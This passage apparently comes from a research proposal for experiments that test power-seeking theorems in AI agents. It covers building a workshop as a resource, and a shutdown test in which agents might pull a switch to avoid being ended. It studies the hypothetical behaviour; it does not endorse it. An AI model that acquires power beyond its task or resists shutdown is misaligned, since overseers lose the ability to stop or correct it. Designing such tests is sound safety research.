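If the world is small enough, the experimenters can calculate the best policy for every goal, so they will know when the workshop is worth building. Suppose it is worth building for 200 of 400 goals, and the agents build it for 160 of those 200 and for 120 of the other 200. It is worth building for only half the goals, but the agents build it for 70% of them, so the 70% figure is not evidence that most goals are better served by building it. The agents build it for 60% of the goals where it is not worthwhile and 80% of the goals where it is, a difference of only 20 percentage points. With 200 goals in each group, chance would rarely shift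 either rate by more than 7 points.

For the shutdown test, the experimenters could announce partway through that the run will end in 20 steps and ask the agent not to touch a switch that would keep the run going. Half the agents would get this message before finishing their task and half afterwards. An agent that has already picked its flower gains nothing by staying on, so its goal wouldn't explain why it pulled the switch.

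A language model also has preferences from its training, such as a tendency to do what people ask. Under the power-seeking theorems, these would be part of its goal, but the experimenters don't know what they are. They could run the same test on agents that learn from scratch and have only the assigned reward, but this could take a long time. Baker and colleagues needed 34 hours of training before their agents locked the ramps, and training for 400 separate goals at that rate would take more than 18 months on the same equipment. Using a simpler world or training a single agent that receives its goal as an input would shorten this.

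So far the experimenters know every recipe in advance. To find out what happens when they don't, one team could use the known recipes to predict which goals favour the workshop, and record its predictions. A second team would then add recipes unknown to both the first team and the agents. Some should need the workshop, and others should let agents make things by hand that used to require it, because if every new recipe pushed the same way, the second team's choice would decide the result. Running the same goals with and without the hidden recipes would show how many predictions failed, and in which direction.

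Even the second team would still have a complete list of options. In an arena with simulated physics, like the hide-and-seek arena, agents could find options that neither team had thought of. Baker and colleagues have published the code for that arena. Calculating the best policy would be impractical, but the experimenters could train agents on each goal twice, once with movable objects and once with everything fixed to the floor. The difference in reward would give a rough estimate of how much building helped with that goal.
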